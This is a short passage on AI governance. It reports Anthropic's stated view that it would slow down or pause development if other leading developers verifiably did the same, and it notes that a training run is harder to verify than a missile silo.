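Anthropic describes a similar verification problem with slowing AI development to give safety research time to catch up. It says it expects it would slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same, but that a company pausing alone would mostly change who is in the lead. Under a joint slowdown or pause, companies would have to check one another's conduct as well as their own systems' work, and Anthropic notes that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo.
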